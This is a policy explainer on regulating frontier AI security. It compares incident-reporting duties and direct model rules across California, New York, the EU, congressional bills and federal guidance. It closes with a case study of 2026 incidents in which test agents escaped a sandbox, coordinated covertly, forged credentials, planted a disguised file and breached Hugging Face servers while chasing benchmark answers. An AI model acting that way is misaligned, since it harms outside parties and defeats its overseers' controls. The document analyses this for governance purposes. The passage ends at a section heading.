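# Regulating the security of frontier AI: incident notification duties, direct rules on models, and their side effects

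## What are the two approaches to regulating frontier AI security?

Frontier AI regulation is the law and policy that governs frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Few companies build them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counted five to ten firms in the United States, with costs of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A government that wants these companies and their models to be more secure can impose notification duties or direct model rules. A notification duty legally requires a company to tell an authority or the affected parties about a defined event within a set time. Direct model rules set conditions on how a developer trains, protects, releases or operates a model, whether or not an incident has happened. Many of the laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 contain elements of both, and the debate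 is largely about which approach to rely on more.

### What there is to secure

A developer's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model where the developer can't monitor it. The developer's other systems need protection too. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a foreign state could steal secret training methods and use them to build its own powerful model, and that insiders might sabotage a company's safety-critical software. Outsiders also need protection because many frontier models now work as agents, using software tools to take actions without a person approving each step.

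Two kinds of event matter here. In a security incident, somebody attacks or compromises a system or its information. For example, a contractor might copy the weights of an unreleased model onto a drive and sell them abroad. In a control incident, an AI system takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits. For example, an agent assigned to test software in a closed environment might find a forgotten network connection and, without being told to, log in to a supplier's server and use its computing power to finish sooner.

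The term "control incident" comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where others write AI, because an executive order prescribes the term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a security incident, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as in the example, where the agent also caused a security incident at the supplier. But if an outsider had planted a hidden instruction that sent the agent there, the agencies would count the action as instructed, and investigators would have an attacker to look for.

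A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not, as would have happened if an engineer had noticed the open connection an hour before the agent did. Misuse, such as a customer having a model write malware, does not fit either description well, because the customer has not broken into the developer's network and the model did what the customer asked. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) groups misuse with malfunction and unintended actions, separately from attacks that target AI systems.

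### The parts of a notification duty

A notification duty covers only formal incident reports, which industry sends to an authority after a specific event. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes this one-way reporting from the continual exchange of warnings among companies and from the work of containing an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* identifies seven dimensions of a reporting system's design, including who submits and receives reports, which incidents count and what happens afterwards. Ortega (2025) specifies most of these for a proposed American duty in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*.

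Ortega puts the duty on the companies that provide frontier systems. They are the natural choice because they hold the logs, but they may not be the first to notice an incident. GovAI, a research organisation, notes in its September 2026 brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators as well as from AI firms. GovAI therefore wants more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions. A company that finds an intruding agent on its servers needs to know whose agent it is to alert the right developer.

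The trigger for reporting is the hardest part to write. A law can require a report only once harm reaches a certain size, or it can try to catch warning signs. Ortega opts for warning signs. Before release, the provider writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose extreme dangers, and an incident is then "any event which weakens a claim made in the national security case". If the provider claimed that the model cannot help a layperson find and exploit software flaws, evidence that it did so would trigger a report even if nobody suffered damage. The weakness is that the provider drafts the claims and could make them vague enough that events would rarely weaken them.

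The sources disagree about whether developers should have to report near misses. GovAI would make these reports mandatory. The Frontier Model Forum would leave most of them to voluntary channels, arguing that broad triggers produce so many reports that officials miss the serious ones. The Forum has an interest in the outcome because its members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which would have to file the reports, but its point about volume still holds. The sources also differ on whether the duty should cover internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, including models that the public cannot use. Ortega's proposal covers only publicly deployed systems, while GovAI would include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

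Ortega gives providers at most 24 hours to report an incident after discovering it. New York's law allows 72 hours, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, European and industry texts by the Washington think tank CSIS. Counting from discovery is fair to developers, who can't report incidents they don't know about, but a company with poor monitoring may never discover an incident and so never have to report it. The Frontier Model Forum worries that short deadlines force companies to report causes before they have found them. A brief first notice followed by a fuller account would address most of that concern.

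The report then needs a recipient who can use it. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that requiring reports does not by itself create the capacity to respond. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, offers a sensible minimum for reports on incidents involving agents: the task the operator assigned, the boundary the agent crossed, the evidence, the effects and the steps taken to contain the incident. GovAI adds that the law should specify which data developers must preserve, because without logs an investigator has only the company's account.

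Reporting regimes differ most in what happens after a firm files a report. In Ortega's design, the agency can coordinate emergency containment, examine the system and require all relevant providers to improve their safeguards. Other designs require only the filing. Some add a safe harbour, a legal promise to shield firms that report, or that meet a standard, from some penalties or liability. GovAI proposes piloting such arrangements to encourage early, candid reporting. Firms must also face a consequence for failing to report, usually a penalty, but this works only if someone else can reveal the incident. This is one reason whistleblower protections so often accompany reporting duties.

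### The four forms of direct model rule

In a pre-release review, a government or an approved body examines a model before the developer releases it. The United States has a voluntary version. CSIS describes a June 2026 executive order under which participating companies may give the government early access to their models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a much stronger proposal in November 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, it includes independent safety testing, government authority to block models deemed unsafe, and mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally. The risk assessments would move the check well ahead of release, to the point where weights first exist and could be stolen, or where an agent first has tools it could misuse.

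Under required security measures, the state sets how well a developer must guard its model weights, networks and staff access. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) outline a full regime of this kind in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, written for the research organisation RAND. Developers of high-risk models would register them, receive a risk tier and submit a security plan for approval. They would then face inspections and government penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), and the regulator could suspend operations. Mitch and colleagues rate this approach highest for security and worst for the burden on industry among the four they compare. The ratings are judgements based on interviews and case studies of seven American compliance regimes. Nobody has yet applied such a regime to AI developers.

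Shutdown powers let the state order a developer to switch off a model, or require the developer to keep the ability to do so. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, included such a provision, and CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York revived it. The British government rejected a similar amendment. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* reports the government's argument that Britain cannot simply turn AI off and that a domestic block would not stop others from building or misusing models elsewhere. Shutdown powers are weakest against open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, because no developer can recall the copies.

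Access limits and export controls restrict who may use a model and where. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that officials lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Using export controls was fast because it required no new statute, but it left little public reasoning for anyone to contest. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal scholars who regard this kind of presidential regulation as less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law.

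### Timing, knowledge and the cost of error

A notification duty takes effect after an incident. It does little for the people already harmed, though a prompt warning may limit the damage. It mainly protects people whom the next incident would have hurt. A direct rule on models applies before an incident, so its requirements must be right in advance.

The two approaches require the state to know very different things. To write a notification duty, a legislature must be able to describe the events it wants reported, whereas a pre-release review with power to block requires it to decide which test results should stop a release. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that anyone can yet do this well, because researchers dispute how to measure dangerous properties, and such properties are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to assess. Their objection applies less to required security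 measures, such as limits on staff access and checks on network traffic. These are old cybersecurity practices, and a regulator can require them without settling what a model might be capable of.

The two approaches also differ in who is harmed by errors. If a notification duty is too narrow or too slow, outsiders suffer harm that an earlier rule might have prevented. If it is too broad, developers lose staff time and officials receive more reports than they can handle. If a direct rule blocks a safe model, the developer loses revenue and the public loses any benefits the model would have brought, though the public's loss is hard to see. If the state approves a dangerous model, outsiders are harmed despite an official assurance that the model was safe.

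Published safety frameworks fall between the two approaches. CSIS compared nine texts and found that all of them require developers to write a safety and security framework, assess their models' risks, adopt measures against those risks and publish the framework, often with redactions. The state thus compels a plan before anything goes wrong but leaves most of the content to the company. Audits go further because an outsider checks the company's practice. Illinois makes outside evaluation compulsory, while California and New York ask developers only to disclose whether they use outside evaluators. A developer can pass an audit against its own framework even if that framework is weak.

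### Models, uses or companies

Most American bills use a compute threshold to decide whom they cover, applying only above a set amount of training computation, such as 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this threshold is becoming a worse proxy for danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, almost certainly fell below the threshold in S.B. 1047 yet could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Such models also improve when they have more time to work on an answer, and that computation does not count as training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) accepts that thresholds are often imperfect but considers them necessary, provided that policymakers can change the metric as well as the number. The underlying dispute is over whether to regulate uses, models or companies. Rules on uses bind the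 bank or employer that applies a model, which can do little about a danger that arose in training. Developers are covered by rules on models, but those rules miss failures that don't involve a particular model, such as the theft of a training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate companies, for example those that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development, much as the law regulates banks as institutions. This is persuasive for security, because theft and sabotage are failures of a firm. However, a spending test would miss a developer that spends less but has a dangerous model.

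The choice of target also affects federalism. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if states measure computation differently, the same model may be covered in one state and exempt in another. This explains the interest in pre-emption, where federal law displaces state law. A federal "floor" would instead leave stricter state laws in force.

### Learning first or preventing first

The argument for reporting starts from how little is known about the risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who take no position on how strict the rules should be, hold that the chief task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to reduce this uncertainty. A detailed rule adopted today would write today's guesses into law. And if evidence of a dangerous property brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look for it. Reports, on the other hand, keep accumulating however the next generation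 of models turns out. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) explains that information about failures shows how and where safeguards break down, so that other developers can correct theirs. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record. Reporting is useful even under strict rules because, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, no safety policy prevents every bad outcome.

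The argument for prevention is that some harms cannot be reversed. A developer cannot retrieve stolen weights, even if it reports the theft, and nobody can recall a pathogen that a model helped to design. Bommasani and colleagues warn of potentially irreversible harms and argue that policymakers need not wait for observed damage before acting, because modelling, simulation and adversarial testing also provide evidence. Ortega compares the worst cases with those in nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, where thousands of people could die in a short time, although he judged in 2025 that the systems then on the market did not appear to pose such a threat. Mitch and colleagues think the choice depends largely on whether a policymaker expects catastrophic harm. One who does has reason to accept strict standards and their costs, while one who does not may prefer industry-led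 or voluntary schemes. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, goes further and wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

Much of the disagreement is about whether small failures will precede large ones. If they do, regulators can learn from a good reporting system in time to prevent the large ones. There is some reason for hope with control incidents, because the agents that broke out of test environments in 2026, including those that breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July, gave warning without causing a catastrophe. Weight theft may give no warning, because a thief needs to succeed only once and a careful one may leave nothing for the developer to discover. In that case, the deadline for notification never starts to run. The case for required security measures is therefore stronger for weights than for the conduct of agents, where regulators can still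 learn a great deal from reports.

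## What do notification duties for AI developers require?

California, New York and the European Union have enacted notification duties for frontier developers, and members of Congress have proposed federal ones. Most of these duties begin with an incident, and the reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers it. Others begin with an activity, such as training a large model, and require a report even if nothing has gone wrong. An incident duty works only if the developer notices a failure and recognises it as reportable. An activity duty doesn't depend on that, so officials can learn which models exist before any of them causes trouble, but most of the reports will describe nothing unusual.

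Training the largest AI models triggered the first federal duty in the United States. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, companies doing this had to give the Commerce Department information such as safety test results before release, as Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024) reported. The department drew its authority from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain controls over the economy for national defence. The department declined to say which companies had to comply, and industry groups objected that government review would slow innovation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress had passed no reporting law for frontier models, so no federal duty of this kind remained.

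### State laws

California's S.B. 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, explain that stricter requirements apply to "large" developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the statutory definition, which covers four kinds of event:

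- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or removes them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

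Developers therefore have nothing to report until somebody has suffered harm, except in the case of deception. In the earlier example of the contractor who sells stolen weights, the developer would owe California a report only if the theft led to death or injury, and by then a warning would be of little use. The developer would not have to report the agent that left its test environment and logged in to a supplier's server unless the agent had deceived the developer and the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

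The law's section on reporting, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so on a literal reading it could exclude a theft of model weights even when use of the weights is about to hurt someone.

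The report can be very short. The law requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A proposal in Eurasia Review for agent incidents would require much more at a minimum, including the evidence and the steps taken to contain the problem. A developer may amend its report if it learns more, but it does not have to.

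Members of the public can report incidents too. Cal OES, the state office that receives the reports, links to a confidential portal for both groups on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Officials must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. They can pass reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the country, so the summary may have to be vague to keep readers from guessing which company it describes.

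A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with over $500 million in revenue. The penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they have the same duty to report. The whistleblower rules may do more than the penalty to make companies comply. Employees who assess or manage risk can take evidence of a violation to the state attorney general, and the law forbids the developer from retaliating.

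Under S.B. 53, a large developer must also send the state a summary, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. This gives officials some view of internal deployment before an incident, though how much they learn depends on how thoroughly the company assesses itself.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or to a billion dollars in damage. The final version adopts California's definition, so it covers much smaller events but, like California's law, leaves out weight theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

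The outside evaluation required by Illinois's S.B. 315 could support incident reporting, because an evaluator with access to a developer's records may find an event that the company missed or chose not to classify as an incident.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains two sets of reporting duties. One applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Kodama and Chen explain that the Act's safety requirements cover any frontier company that used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. This threshold is a tenth of California's. The other set, in Article 73, applies to high-risk AI systems, which are finished products for sensitive uses, such as software that screens job applicants.

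For general-purpose models, the details are in Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did, must show that it complies with the Act by other adequate means. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office by deadlines that vary with the harm:

- two days for a serious disruption to critical infrastructure
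- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The contractor's sale of the weights would therefore trigger a five-day reporting deadline in Europe even if nobody was hurt. For security, this is the most important difference between the Code and the American state laws. However, the deadline might not apply in this example, because the Act's requirements cover models deployed in the EU and the model was unreleased. The agent's break-in to a supplier's server might also be reportable as a cybersecurity breach if it was serious enough.

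The Code largely spares companies from having to explain an incident before they understand it. After the first report, a signatory sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Its reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause and any corrective measures. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, says in its summary of Commitment 9 that signatories must also look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and downstream developers a way to report them.

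Those outside channels matter because companies' own monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Where a deadline runs from discovery, as in California, requiring companies to look for incidents also makes it harder for them to benefit from not knowing. It is less clear how the signatories have put this into practice. The Future of Life Institute reviewed material from 2025 and earlier and found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

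Article 73 has similar deadlines but a different purpose. The supplier of a high-risk system has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. Those include serious harm to health, property or the environment and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Article 73 has no separate category for stolen weights. Sidhu and colleagues observe that its definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. The article would be relevant if, for example, a hospital's diagnostic software injured a patient, but it does little to secure the frontier model on which the software runs.

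### Two bills in Congress

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would create a much broader duty than any of these laws. The Commerce Secretary would have 180 days to designate which models and developers the bill covers, using thresholds based on capability or other criteria. A covered developer would then have seven days to report after it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. Including reasonable belief is useful because a company could not postpone the deadline simply by leaving its investigation unfinished.

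Even if nobody has been harmed, developers would have to report stolen weights, attempted thefts that had a credible prospect of success, and a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems. Both the contractor's sale and the agent's intrusion would be reportable. The bill exempts some behaviour that arises solely in an evaluation designed to elicit it, provided that the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not indicate how it would act in deployment. This last condition is open to dispute, because developers run such evaluations to learn how a model might behave later.

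The bill would also require developers to report more than incidents. A developer would have to report that its model could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It would also have to report if a model has shown, unprompted, that it can greatly accelerate AI research and the developer believes this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. These duties depend on what the developer has learned about its model, possibly long before release. Ball and Ramakrishnan's warning about regulating on evidence of danger applies here, because a developer that tests less will have less to report.

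The near-miss clause covers only events that were reasonably likely to happen, would have posed a serious risk, and were prevented by luck or something else unrelated to the developer's safeguards. Suppose an engineer finds the forgotten network connection during a scheduled security check. The company would not have to report it, because its own controls worked. It would have to file a report if the connection merely happened to be down that day, assuming the danger was serious enough. This rule would spare officials many minor reports, but it would also deprive them of evidence, useful to other developers, about which safeguards work.

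Commerce would pass urgent reports on to congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours if they involved an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days otherwise. The department could subpoena records and impose penalties of up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counting separately. A company that withheld a report for 30 days could thus face up to $60 million, a far stronger incentive than California's. The bill would also restrict the use of reports against the companies that file them.

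S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, would instead use the Pentagon's purchasing power. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2026. It would cover companies that hold or seek Defense Department AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if they have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years or use a model from a company that has. This spending test resembles the one Ball and Ramakrishnan favour.

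Contractors would have to report known or suspected material incidents affecting the security of their models, including espionage, theft and sabotage. They would have 72 hours to report any information or event that presented an acute national security risk, and the Secretary of Defense would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees. Contractors would also have to report on their security activities, including staff vetting, access controls and protection of model weights, with each bid and at least every 90 days afterwards.

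S. 5601 fits the contractor's theft best of all these texts, because it is about insiders. It fits the agent's intrusion less well, because it deals more with attacks on a company's models than with what the models do. It would also place no duties on a developer that neither holds nor seeks Pentagon contracts, however dangerous its models were. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of its May 2026 agreements with eight companies, so whether such a scheme covers even a leading developer can depend on the developer's relations with the Pentagon.

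### The White House demand of October 2026

In October 2026 the federal government demanded incident reports without waiting for Congress. Anthropic had disclosed that models under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website and sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, responded that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to repair the harm. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* reported that the leaders called notification a national security obligation. It also cited Axios's observation that their statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalties.

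The legal basis is equally unclear. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting a few days later, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its chairman, Jay Clayton, then said in an interview that the task force was considering mandatory reporting requirements (MeriTalk, 2026), which suggests that companies were not already under a binding duty. Clayton also referred to the White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September, but that accord is voluntary. The demand is best understood as political pressure, though companies have reasons to take it seriously. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, notes that the administration had earlier signalled a willingness to use existing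 laws against companies with unsafe products.

The task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and one of its vice chairs, to design a reporting process. Stan writes that the process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and other problems. In November, Michael described progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. By then, officials were also discussing liability relief for firms that report.

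The most recent step came on 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the milestones the article lists concerns incident reports. The task force's recommendations are due in February 2027, whether its 120 days run from its creation on 4 October or from the adoption of its charter on 15 October.

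### The voluntary federal guidance

The day after the task force's first meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. It sets out ten practices, three of them about reporting. Companies should first meet their legal obligations, such as cybersecurity reports to CISA. They should then voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) adds that these voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised. Companies should also notify everyone whose systems the agent broke into, even if it only used them to reach another target.

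The guidance defines near misses more broadly than Moran's bill does. It covers incidents prevented by either luck or a safeguard, so the engineer's discovery of the open connection would count either way. The guidance's weakness is that a company can keep the episode to itself without penalty.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying that the guidance is aimed particularly at agents that have not yet been deployed and have reduced safeguards. The other texts cover this stage less directly. Under the guidance, developers should preserve the weights, test environments and logs that an investigator would need, including records of actions that the system blocked. GovAI wants the law itself to specify such data.

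Voluntary standards can acquire legal force indirectly. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and the definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. NIST is planning further voluntary work, which would not require companies to file incident reports. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it intends to revise its main incident-response guide for AI and to study what information AI incident reports should contain.

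### How the duties compare

The table sets out the main terms. The two congressional bills are proposals, and New York's deadline applies from January 2027.

| Instrument | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Penalty or pressure | Near misses | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents: injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception | California: 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger. New York: 72 hours | California: Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority for imminent danger | California: up to $1 million per violation for large developers | No, but dangerous deception counts without harm | California: yes, with quarterly risk summaries from large developers |
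| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Serious incidents, including weight theft | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | European AI Office | Commission enforcement from August 2026 | No separate duty | Unclear for models not on the EU market |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Loss-of-control behaviour, weight theft, dangerous capabilities | 7 days, faster for imminent or ongoing risk | Commerce Department, which informs Congress | Up to $2 million per day | Yes, if the developer's safeguards played no part in preventing harm | Yes, with no requirement that the model be released |
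| S. 5601 | Material security incidents and acute national security risks | 72 hours for acute risks; recertification every 90 days | Defense Department | Access to Pentagon contracts | Only if they present an acute risk | Covers the security of contractors' models generally |
| Super Intelligence Force statement | Incidents involving a company's models | Immediately | Process still in preparation | None specified | Not settled | Yes: test models prompted the statement |
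| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Control incidents in training and evaluation | No binding deadline | NIST, the NSA and affected parties | None | Yes | Yes, its main focus |

One incident could require several of these reports, with different deadlines and definitions. To limit duplication, California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and developers may then choose to comply with that instead. The current federal guidance would probably not qualify, because it lets companies decide whether to report control incidents. If Michael's standards turn out stricter, California could designate them even without an act of Congress. California could then enforce these voluntary federal standards against developers that opted in, because failing to meet them would violate state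 law.

Some problems would remain even if governments agreed on a single form. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of S.B. 53 with the EU's AI Act, which found that neither law combines related incidents that are too small to report individually. An agent that probed a hundred companies without seriously harming any of them might therefore never appear in an official report. The comparison also found that neither law has a way to escalate an incident on the grounds that its harm would be irreversible, as with a theft of weights. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, which in California could determine how many times a developer pays the $1 million penalty.

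Outside the United States and the EU, developers face few comparable duties. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, counting the EU as one, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Reporting duties in these jurisdictions mostly fall on businesses that use AI, not on the companies that build the models. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to report unlawful content and misuse by users, but the Future of Life Institute notes that they are not directly tied to catastrophic or frontier-safety events. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. If a foreign company's agent breaks into systems in a country without such arrangements, the government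 may find out only from the press or because the developer chooses to tell it.

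## Would these duties have caught the incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into a company's servers and a government website, sent police a false homicide tip and filed visa applications nobody had requested. California had already passed S.B. 53, but the law probably did not require either developer to report any of these episodes, largely because of how it defines an incident. A wider definition would not have been enough, because in two cases the developer took about two months to notice what its agent had done, and a report with only the legally required contents would have given officials very little information.

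### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran the models as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and switched off some safeguards to test the models' full abilities. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity that followed, with a smaller part played by GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells commercially.

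The agents, which were supposed to work separately, used an internal software server to post messages to each other. From July 8 they also used it to reach the internet, and they then looked for answers to their exercises on Hugging Face. Between July 11 and July 13 they ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, but the only customer content the agents reached was a set of ExploitGym solutions.

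The exercises helped cause the incident. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most agents already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring would have accepted, but they kept going because they had read a public description of a stricter scoring method.

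Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, and on July 20 the two companies found they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that the authorities already had a report of the breach by then. But that report dated from before either company understood what had happened.

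### Applying California's definition

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to disclose any of this. Three of S.B. 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents for several days, but nobody died or was injured. The events fall even further short of the category for catastrophes, since catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

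That leaves deception, which has three elements. One is that the model used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have done this, or may just have tried every available means of solving the task. Writing in July, they could not tell whether the agents had hidden their efforts. OpenAI's August report provides some evidence of deception, since the agents forged administrator credentials for the internal server and planted a file there under a trusted name. But thezvi argues in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* that the model was not working hard to cover its tracks and that OpenAI didn't look. The breach satisfies this element if fooling a developer's access controls counts as deception, but that is doubtful if the model has to mislead people.

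The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think this condition was arguably met, because ExploitGym was meant to test hacking skills in a closed environment, not to produce an attack on a real company. Events in May strengthen their case. Agents working on two tasks unrelated to hacking, one involving a spreadsheet and the other a missing protein database file, had already tried to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

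The last element, that the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena regard a breach with no injuries and limited financial damage as a long way from mass casualties. But "demonstrates" could also refer to what the event revealed about the model, rather than the harm it caused. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for the world, and by July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model. A regulator could cite both as evidence of increased risk. However, Arnold and Llerena observe that most improvements in capability increase the potential for harm, so reading the law this way could make a great deal reportable. The statute's wording permits this reading, but a developer that disagreed would have a reasonable defence.

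Under S.B. 53, a developer also has to establish both deception and increased risk before it knows whether it must report, and it can seldom establish either without an investigation. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and hacking, and security failures.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws would give the same result. Europe's rules might have missed most of the breach for a different reason. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, they may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of it. OpenAI could still have to report GPT-5.6 Sol's part if it offered that model in the EU. Of the measures before Congress, Representative Moran's bill fits best, because it lists a model's attempts to gain unauthorised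 access and does not require harm.

### Medicare, Philadelphia and the visa forms

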